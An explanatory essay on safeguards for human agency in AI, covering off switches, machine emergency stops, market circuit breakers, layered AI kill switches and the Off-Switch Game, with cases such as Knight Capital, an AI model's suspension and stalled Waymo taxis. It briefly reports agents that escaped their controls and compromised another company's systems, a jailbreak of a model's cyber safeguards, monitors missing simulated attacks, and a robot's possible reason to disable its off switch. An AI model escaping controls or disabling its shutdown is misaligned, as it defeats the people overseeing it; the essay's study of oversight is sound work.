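# Safeguards for human agency in AI systems: off switches, feature controls, approvals and impact assessment

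## What counts as a safeguard for human agency

Human agency is a person's capacity to make their own choices and act on them with real effect. A safeguard for human agency is any device, setting, rule or procedure meant to preserve that capacity when an AI system is in use. Examples include off switches, permission prompts, settings that disable a single function, assessments that an organisation completes before release, and measurements of how the system affects people afterwards. Engineers, regulators and campaigners tend to call all of these "safeguards", so they can easily misunderstand each other.

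A clinic might install an AI assistant to handle its inbox. The assistant reads patients' messages, sorts them by urgency, drafts replies and books appointments. It runs on a model, a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a patient's message, into an output, such as a draft reply. Because the assistant also sends messages and changes the diary, it is an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It probably bought the assistant from a software company, which may rent the model from somebody else.

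Suppose that in its first month the assistant files two urgent messages as routine. Everyone agrees that it needs a safeguard, but they have different ones in mind. The engineer at the software company thinks this means an off switch that stops the whole assistant without leaving bookings half made. The interface designer thinks of an approval prompt that asks the receptionist for permission before each reply goes out. The clinic's lawyer wants an impact assessment on file, which is a structured estimate of how the system will affect patients, with stricter controls if the estimated effects are bad. The receptionist, who uses the assistant, wants to turn off the urgency sorting but keep the drafts, which save her an hour a day. The patient whose message about chest pain sat unread until Thursday has never seen the assistant's screen. She wants somebody to check how long people now wait, and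 a way to reach a human.

The clinic could grant any one of these requests, ignore the other four, and truthfully announce that it had added a safeguard.

### Choosing, acting and feeling in control

The definition of agency has two parts, making a choice and acting on it, and an AI system can damage either one alone. If an assistant shows a patient only two of the available appointment times, she can still book one, but she has fewer options to choose from. Another patient may know which doctor she wants but find no way to ask for him, so she can't act on her choice.

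Stop buttons and overrides (an override lets a person replace a system's output or decision with their own) mostly protect a person's ability to act on a choice. They do little against manipulation, which affects the choice itself. This is one reason not to treat "safeguard" as a synonym for "control". *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) lists four features that an AI system should have if it is to respect autonomy: human override, information about how the system operates, interfaces that do not manipulate, and support for the autonomy of groups.

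Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, have long treated agency and autonomy as fundamental without agreeing on what the words mean. As Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?*, describe the field, researchers use both words for a wide range of things to do with the sense of control, material independence and identity, and it is unclear how far these uses are compatible. Bennett and colleagues sorted the differences in meaning along several dimensions:

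- **Self-causality and identity.** Did I bring this about, and does it express who I am?
- **Experience and material reality.** Do I feel in control, and can I in fact change anything?
- **Time-scale.** Agency over the next second differs from agency over the next ten years. An approval prompt might protect the first while a receptionist's ability to judge urgency slowly fades.
- **Independence and interdependence.** Some people exercise agency by acting alone, and some through others' help.

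These dimensions help identify what a safeguard has missed, but they are less useful for building one. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a later review of HCI research, criticizes them for not mapping readily onto concrete controls. The criticism is fair, since "self-causality" isn't a feature a designer can add. The review instead reserves "agency" for the intention that starts an action and "control" for the means of carrying it out. This distinction seems wrong for safeguards. Under it, the patient who wants a particular doctor but can't ask for him would still have her full agency and lack only control, yet badly designed systems harm people by leaving them with intentions they can't act on.

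There is fairly good evidence that people's feeling of control can differ from their real influence. Psychologists measure this feeling either by asking people about it or by using an effect called intentional binding. When people act voluntarily and cause a clear outcome, they tend to perceive the action and the outcome as closer together in time than they were. Researchers ask participants to estimate the interval and treat a shortened estimate as a sign that they felt in control.

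*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) applied this to people who give a computer an instruction and let it do the rest. In the first experiment, participants pressed either the space bar to give a general instruction or one of four arrow keys to give a specific one, and the computer spoke a command in response in a synthetic voice. The second experiment put the task inside a game, to make the outcome meaningful to the players, and added direct questions. Participants felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. But when asked afterwards, they judged that they had caused the final outcome, provided that it was meaningful and their command had been specific.

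Pressing a key in an online experiment is very different from telling an agent to reorganise a clinic's diary. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, also points out that recent work has questioned whether implicit measures of this kind predict how users fare. Still, the pattern matters for agents in particular, because much of what they do is several steps removed from anything a person typed. A receptionist who tells the assistant to "sort out Monday" may have little sense of having moved the fourteen appointments it reschedules. In earlier experiments that Didion and colleagues review, heavy assistance from a computer similarly lowered people's sense of agency, even when it helped them reach their goals.

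The opposite mismatch may also occur. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home and office visits. Participants reported a stronger sense of agency more often than any other experience, and this sense persisted through some serious failures. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It confirmed several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, because she felt that AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to more than 80 percent.

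Perhaps it had, but the study can't establish this because it relies largely on daily users' self-reports. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, also warn that a boost to perceived agency may not become lasting capacity. When users report feeling in control, that is evidence of the feeling, so testing a safeguard also requires checking whether they can change what happens.

### Whose agency

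The clinic's assistant could affect the agency of at least four groups. The receptionist is a user. The practice manager and the software company's support staff are operators, who configure the assistant and keep it running. The patients are affected persons, people who are the subject or target of the system's actions, whether or not they use it. The fourth group is the public, which has to live with how clinics change once most of them have installed similar systems.

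A safeguard that helps one group can harm another. If the receptionist turns off the urgency sorting, she decides the order of the queue again, and patients gain or lose depending on how good her judgement is at the end of the week. In some workplaces the user is the one who needs protecting. Van de Poel and colleagues describe automated greenhouses where workers wear devices that record data about their work, while performance rankings push them to compete with one another. These workers are users in the sense that they wear the devices, but that gives them no power over the rankings.

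Individual controls serve the public less well than any other group. Participants in the study by Beacock and colleagues gained personal confidence but rarely felt they had any influence over AI's direction. One of them, a German actor and writer, said she felt powerless over its effect on society: "I can't stop it." A setting on her phone would not have helped. Van de Poel and colleagues criticise common approaches to AI ethics on this ground, arguing that people's capacity to govern themselves also depends on institutions and social norms, which no single user can change.

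Even within one group, people differ in what agency means to them. The same white paper discusses the criticism that many technologies for disabled people aim to let them live as much as possible like everyone else, when some of them have their own ways of doing things and would rather have support for those. One job of human-centred design research, the study of people, their tasks and their setting, is to find out what kind of independence users want. A designer who skips that question may build a sound safeguard for a kind of independence they never wanted.

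### One heading for everything

Some of the confusion about the word goes back to European policy. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent panel, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's draft guidelines of December 2018 drew more than 500 comments. The final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), set out seven requirements for AI systems, the first of which was "human agency and oversight". After a trial with companies and other organisations in the second half of 2019, the group turned the requirements into *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist that organisations could use to examine their own systems.

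Under that first heading, "human agency and oversight", the list has two sets of questions. The first set, on agency and autonomy, concerns whether people know they are dealing with a machine, whether they might rely on it too much, and whether it could lead to attachment, addiction or manipulation. The second, on oversight, concerns who supervises the system, what training they have had, how the organisation detects and responds to harmful effects, and whether there is a "stop button" or other procedure to abort an operation safely. The heading therefore covers problems as different as lonely customers growing attached to a chatbot and the need to halt a machine.

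The High-Level Expert Group on AI says that oversight helps ensure that a system does not undermine human autonomy, which makes oversight a means of protecting agency. The group defines oversight broadly. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the glossary describes as often neither possible nor desirable. "Human-on-the-loop" covers intervention during design and monitoring during operation. "Human-in-command" includes supervising a system's effects on society, deciding not to use it in a given situation, and being able to override a decision. A board that declines to buy the clinic's assistant and a receptionist who corrects one booking could both count as humans in command.

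The trial version of the list followed the stop-button question with another, about whether the procedure aborts the process entirely, aborts it in part, or hands control to a person. This usefully distinguished three different safeguards, but the 2020 list includes only the stop-button question.

The person who controls a safeguard can also be different from the person whose agency it is meant to protect. The High-Level Expert Group on AI recognises this in its glossary, which has separate entries for the end-user, the "user" in a wider sense that includes system administrators, and the "subject", who is anyone the system affects, such as a person whose benefits depend on its output. Yet the group suggests that designers, developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers could complete the assessment. Its examples do not include subjects, although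 a later part of the list covers stakeholder participation.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) divides the heading into "human control", which includes the ability to intervene in a system and stop it, and "human-AI relationship", which covers whether people understand the system, trust it and find it satisfactory. This division is clearer, but the second category depends heavily on users' perceptions, and the patient with chest pain does not fit easily into either. According to McCormack and Bendechache, the seven principles later informed the design of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

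### Four questions that place a safeguard

With names this loose, it is more useful to ask four plain questions about any proposed safeguard.

A safeguard may cover a whole system, one feature or a single action. A switch that halts a warehouse robot covers the whole system. A phone setting that turns off automatic message summaries covers one feature and leaves everything else running. A banking app that requires confirmation before a payment leaves the account covers a single action.

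Safeguards differ in who holds them. A driver who can take the wheel back from a lane-keeping system holds a safeguard as a user. A hospital that can suspend a diagnostic tool on every ward holds one as a deployer, and a developer holds one if it can withdraw a faulty model from all its customers. A loan applicant with the right to have a human reconsider a refusal holds one as an affected person. The public holds safeguards only through institutions, such as a regulator with the power to order a product off the market.

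Safeguards can work before, during or after an AI system is used. A trial with real patients works before use because it can delay a launch. A prompt that appears while an agent is running works during use. A monthly count of complaints works after use, and can help later users more than the people who complained.

A safeguard can be all-or-nothing, like a setting that is either on or off, or graded, becoming stronger in steps as the assessed risk or impact rises. For example, an expenses system might pay a £20 claim automatically, send a £200 claim to a manager, and require two signatures for a £2,000 claim.

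The questions have quite different answers for the five requests at the clinic. The last column adds whose agency each safeguard mainly protects, because it is often not the holder's.

| Safeguard | Covers | Holder | Works | Form | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Whole assistant | Software company or practice manager | During use | All-or-nothing | Patients and staff |
| Approval prompt | One reply | Receptionist | During use | All-or-nothing for each reply | Patients |
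| Impact assessment with matching controls | Whole assistant | Clinic | Before use | Graded | Patients |
| Setting for urgency sorting | One feature | Receptionist, if the manager allows it | During use | All-or-nothing | Receptionist |
| Monitoring of waiting times | Effects of the whole assistant | Clinic or an outside body | After use | Graded, if the response grows with the delay | Patients and the public |

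Patients appear four times in the last column but never in the holder column. Each of those four safeguards depends on someone else noticing a problem and caring enough to act, and that person may be busy or have reasons to keep the assistant running. The patient's other request, for a way to reach a human being, is the only one that would give her something she could use herself. It also requires someone to answer the phone, in addition to software.

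## Stopping the whole system

Successfully stopping an AI system takes several steps, though laws and the press often call an off switch a kill switch, which makes it sound like one quick action. If the clinic's assistant starts cancelling appointments at random, somebody has to notice (detection) and decide that it should stop (decision). The order has to reach the right computer (signal), and the assistant has to stop acting (halt). It then has to end up in a safe state, where the stop itself does no harm. For the clinic, that might mean no half-made bookings, with urgent messages going straight to the receptionist. Somebody has to check that the assistant has stopped, including any second copy that handles evening messages (verification), and find out what went wrong before switching it back on (restart).

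The switch itself covers only the signal and the halt. Many of the failures below happened at the other steps.

### Emergency stops on machines

The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the rules for the red emergency stop button on a factory machine. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the button must work at all times. The stop overrides all the machine's other functions except protective ones, such as fire suppression and the release of trapped people. It stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

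ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first weighing the consequences. This may be the most useful rule for AI, because it makes designers work out those consequences before an emergency. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller can press the button immediately, but the clinic's practice manager can do so only if the software company has already worked out what happens to the forty unread messages in the queue. Otherwise, she will probably hesitate, with good reason.

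Another advantage of the factory button is that anyone within reach can press it, so the people in danger can often stop the machine themselves. AI systems rarely offer this. ISO still treats the button as a backup and doesn't let manufacturers use it in place of guards and other protection.

Stopping safely doesn't always mean cutting the power. ISO notes that some equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck, which grips a piece of metal while the machine works on it. If an electromagnet lets go of a spinning workpiece, the stop has created a new danger. A related standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, as the equipment supplier Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains. The US standard NFPA 79 has the same three, which Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*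 describes in plain terms:

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once. The machine then stops in its own time, so a heavy saw blade may go on turning for a while.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop under power and then cuts the power. A robot arm can use its motors to brake before it goes dead.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. A machine tool might hold its position like this while an operator checks a part.

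ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, presumably because a machine with live power might move again. The choice between them depends on a risk assessment.

The categories apply fairly well to software. Shutting off the clinic's assistant immediately would be a category 0 stop, and might leave a patient with her old appointment cancelled and no new one. In a category 1 stop, the assistant would finish or undo the current booking, pass its unread messages to the receptionist, and then lose its access to the diary. A category 2 stop would leave it logged in but idle, which would be fine while somebody checks a setting but a bad idea if they suspect a problem with the software itself.

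Some systems have to keep operating for a while before they are safe. The safety engineer John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), distinguishes systems that can simply switch off from those that must keep running until they reach a "minimum risk state". A driverless car may need tens of seconds to slow down and pull over. A ship may need several days to reach port, or may have to hold its position until a rescue crew arrives. McDermid considers this the hardest kind of stop to vouch for, because the system has to keep working safely after part of it, possibly the AI, has failed.

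### Automatic stops in financial markets

When a system acts faster than people can follow, a person may be too slow to stop it. Stock exchanges address this by deciding in advance when to halt trading. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, describes three thresholds based on how far the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading across the market for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. Trading in an individual stock also pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a set band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds.

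Automatic trading halts take effect when prices reach set thresholds, so nobody has to judge during a panic whether conditions are bad enough to stop the market. Their weakness is that the thresholds depend only on prices, so the market halts in the same way whether the cause is terrible news or faulty software.

Exchanges also plan how trading restarts. According to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), traders can cancel or change their waiting orders during a 15-minute halt and enter certain new ones. Trading in each stock then resumes through an auction. On two of the NYSE group's exchanges, if the auction can't produce a price within set limits, the exchange widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. Such a halt protects traders' agency by giving them time to reconsider and letting them act on what they decide.

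European law goes further and requires trading firms to have their own off switch. *Kill functionality*, Article 12 of a 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading, obliges an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without this information, it would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

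Firms asked whether kill functionality had to be a single button. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may use several switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. ESMA also suggested gradual procedures to limit the risk of market disorder when a firm withdraws its orders.

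Cancelling orders can't undo completed trades, so stopping a trading system slowly can be nearly as bad as not stopping it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs a failure at the American broker Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. Knight had installed new software on its order router, the program that splits up customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders triggered the old code, which no longer had a working count of completed trades and so kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades, which lost Knight more than $460 million.

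An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff watched a large position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it wasn't linked to the router, so it couldn't stop the orders automatically. Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading. While doing so, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

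Someone could presumably have disconnected the router at any moment, but Knight had no rule requiring it, so its technicians kept looking for the fault. Other traders could not stop the router. For 45 minutes they bought and sold some stocks at prices that Knight's mistake had moved, which helped some of them and hurt others. Knight later settled the SEC's case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

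### The layers of an AI shutdown

A large AI model may run on thousands of chips in several buildings and reach its users through other companies' software, so there are many places to stop it and many people who might have to do so. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji organise the problem by level. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control over the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also offers stops that range from narrowly targeted to broad.

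The table applies this approach to five layers, with typical owners and examples.

| Layer | Who can act | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Operator of the machine, or whoever issues a licence built into the chip | Disconnect one chip | Withhold permission from every chip of a type |
| Data centre | Data-centre operator | Shut down one server | Cut power to the building |
| Network | Internet provider or network administrator | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |
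| Model service | Developer, or a cloud company that offers the model | Suspend one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Agent software | Deployer or software supplier | Halt one request | Halt every agent in a company account |

The clinic directly controls only the last layer. If its assistant misbehaves, the practice manager can stop it there without affecting anyone else. If the model's developer withdraws the model, every clinic that depends on it loses its assistant at the same time, including those where it worked well. Cutting power to the data centre would probably also stop the work of unrelated customers.

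Agent software can also stop a system by removing the access an agent needs to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the agent's credentials, which give the agent access to other systems. In the clinic, the assistant could no longer open the diary, even if the model behind it were still running.

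Feldgoise and colleagues stress that the right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may be able to cut off that person's access. If an agent is running somewhere its deployer doesn't know about, stopping it may take several broader switches and the cooperation of several owners. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident comes from, what is the least disruptive action that would end it, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. These questions are sensible, but they take time to answer. A deployer who first looks up the cloud company's emergency number during an emergency is in much the same position as Knight's technicians.

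All of this also depends on detection, which is still unreliable. Axios reports that in tests of Anthropic's automated monitoring, the system missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. OpenAI overhauled its response system after agents escaped their intended controls and compromised another company's systems. It has tried to speed up the decision that follows an alarm by requiring responders to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Like fixed thresholds, a default pause is a good idea because people under pressure then need a reason to continue instead of a reason to stop. But 30 minutes may still be too slow, since Knight lost its money in 45 minutes.

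#### Chips that need permission to run

An ordinary off switch works only if its signal gets through, so the system keeps running if somebody has cut the connection. With a keep-alive signal, the chip runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so cutting the connection stops it. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), an article in *Scientific American*, reports a version described by Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in which a message has to arrive from "the authorities" every minute.

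The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed a similar scheme called an operating licence. Data centres would periodically renew the licence keys that keep their AI chips unlocked, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), which opposes such schemes. The 2025 paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists chip kill switches among the possible controls at data centres, along with limits on the connections between chips.

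The choice of interval between messages is a trade-off between stopping a system quickly and keeping it running through network failures. If the chips needed a signal every minute, the authorities could stop a system almost at once, but a network failure of more than a minute would also stop every hospital, bank and clinic that relied on those chips. A licence that lasted for months would keep systems running through a network failure, but it would do little about an emergency that lasted an afternoon unless the authorities could revoke it early.

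Whoever sends the signal would also have power over everyone who uses the chips, and so would anyone who learned to block or forge it. CNAS (2024) supports more research on such mechanisms but cites the Clipper chip as a warning. This US National Security Agency device had severe security flaws and a built-in back door that let officials read private data. Axios reports that CNAS also acknowledges that existing licensing technology would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass it, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to put it in every such chip.

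#### Copies beyond the provider's reach

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He described a global cutoff as almost impossible. Defenders also have to know where a system is running, which is easy for a company that runs the model on its own servers and much harder once copies exist elsewhere.

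Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers produced by training. A person with suitable hardware can then run the model without contacting the developer again. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can take down the download page and publish a warning, which prevents some new copies. But neither step shuts down the existing copies, because each owner decides whether to keep running theirs.

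This loss of control can also benefit users. A clinic that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it even if a distant company or government withdraws the model. This makes the clinic's agency more secure, but its patients depend more on the clinic to notice faults and act on them. A keep-alive signal would restore some outside control over copies on chips that require it, but people could still run models on older chips that don't.

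### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government order led to the shutdown of a widely used AI model within hours, though the shutdown went further than the order required.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

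The US government learned of the report. An administration official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a directive that placed both models under export controls. The directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

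Anthropic disabled both models for everybody, including Americans, because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The directive had not ordered a general public shutdown, as the news service CADE points out. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers and objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a narrow flaw.

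European trading firms have to record which algorithm sent each order so that they can cancel some orders and leave the rest. Anthropic had no equivalent record of who was a foreign national, but it could turn off individual models, so customers could still use its others, including Claude Opus 4.8. A business that had built something around Fable 5 in its first three days had to move to a weaker model over a weekend, which was less damaging than having no model at all.

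On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored that model to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there too.

Fable 5 returned with a narrower control in place of the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. If the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead of Fable 5. Anthropic reports the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

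The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block with a wider margin than in any earlier launch, stopping many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags, so it is hard to tell how much work this narrower control disrupts. Programmers whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer from a weaker model, and they know why.

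It's also unclear how much danger the shutdown averted. Anthropic tested several less capable models, both its own and other companies', and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the one demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and it could run the full comparison only after the order came. The government had to act on what it knew at the time, and the official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down while the government strengthened its own defences. Anthropic and its partners have since begun work on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses.

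The government could order Fable 5 to be stopped, and Anthropic could carry out the order. Neither the system's users nor the possible victims of cyberattacks, whom the order was meant to protect, had any part in the decision.

### When stopping does the harm

Fable 5 could go offline without physically blocking anything, but driverless cars that stop can obstruct a road. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. More than 1,500 driverless taxis run by Waymo stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a later city hearing. At least three of them obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

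Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go on. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up, and cars waited for answers in the middle of traffic.

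Requiring a person's confirmation protects other road users when one car is unsure how to proceed, but it produces a queue when hundreds of cars need confirmation at once. In this case, the precaution stopped cars without anyone deciding to stop them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. This raised the question of what such cars would do in an earthquake, flood or fire if they lost contact with their remote staff. A keep-alive signal would make this problem worse, since any loss of contact would stop every machine that relied on the signal.

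Waymo eventually suspended the service deliberately and in a more orderly way. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This resembles a category 1 stop, because the cars kept their power until they reached a safe place. But in at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, and the city's first responders dealt with at least two themselves.

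At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and agreed with city officials that it relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars. Officials complained that the company had been slow to answer them when they were trying to clear the streets, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo said it had adjusted its driving software and trained its hotline staff, but it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car. Without those figures, the city can't easily judge whether the next mass stop would go better.

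After more trouble with the cars in November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles tried a narrower stop. It ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", but let its taxis keep using city streets (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A day after that report, Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described a storm in which several taxis couldn't get through flooded streets. Waymo paused its San Francisco service, but the cars had already caused traffic jams.

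## Who decides to stop a system, and on what grounds

Waymo itself decided to pause its taxis during the November storm, but it took them off California's freeways only after a state agency ordered it to. The company could have stopped its cars in both cases.

Any arrangement for stopping an AI system has to settle who may give the order, what has to happen first, how much of the system they may stop, and how somebody can challenge or lift the order. It also rests on the assumption, worth checking first, that a person's decision will improve on what the system would have done alone.

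### What a person's decision is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine built to help a person would have reason to let that person switch it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action with an uncertain true value, U, to a human. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

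A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything U might be, weighted by probability. Without her, the robot can only go by the average value of the action, so it acts if that average is positive and otherwise switches itself off. Leaving the choice to her adds the difference:

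E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the clinic's assistant could move forty appointments to free a morning for urgent cases. With probability 0.8 the change is worth +10, and with probability 0.2 it is worth −20 because some of the forty patients can't safely wait. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the assistant first asks a practice manager who can tell the two cases apart, she allows the good change and blocks the bad one, so asking is worth 8 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

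Managers make mistakes. To simplify the paper's model, suppose the manager chooses wrongly at the same rate, e, whether a change is good or bad. Blocking good changes then lowers the average value of waiting by 8e and allowing bad ones lowers it by 4e, leaving 8 − 12e. Once e exceeds one third, the clinic would do better if the assistant didn't ask. At one half, the manager's choices are no better than chance, and waiting is worth only 2.

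Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more erratic human. If β is 10, the manager wrongly blocks the good change about 27 percent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, still more than acting at once.

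For a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a general formula for what waiting adds:

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking someone who responds to what is actually good for her. The second is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random. A robot that is confident in its best guess has little to gain from asking an erratic human. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

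An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but designers can't fix this by making it as uncertain as possible. A machine with too little confidence gets little done, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The model covers only a single decision, and its robot already aims to benefit the human, which is much of what engineers are trying to achieve. Waiting does no harm in the model, whereas Waymo's cars blocked traffic while they waited for an answer. The robot's only source of new information is the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, find out more for itself and then decide.

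### Whose costs count

Another simplification in the game is that the person at the switch is also the one who gains or loses. With commercial AI, these are usually different people.

In the clinic example, suppose the bad outcome falls entirely on patients, and the company that holds the switch earns money either way. The company will allow the action every time, so waiting is worth 4, the same as having no switch. If the switch belongs instead to an official who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for the benefits of letting the system run, the official may stop everything, which is worth 0. Both can tell good actions from bad ones perfectly well, but they have reasons to ignore the difference.

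Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that even an AI company with a kill switch would lack the incentive to use it, because a shutdown would hurt its competitive position and disrupt its operations. This may help explain why some people in the industry want a legal requirement. A rule that binds every company reduces the fear of losing customers to a competitor by stopping alone. In September 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches, just after his company's chief executive had called for slower AI progress and rivals had backed the call.

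Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong. Without the right policies, he said, "they have no prayer in a kill switch system." Advance policies also help with the incentive problem, because it is easier to promise a shutdown during a quiet period than to order one in the week of a product launch. However, the company can also use a quiet period to rewrite its policy.

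The US government can already step in, as it did when it used export controls against Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, who objects that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard. Export law deals with who may receive a technology, so it's a strange tool for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to run.

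### The AI Kill Switch Act

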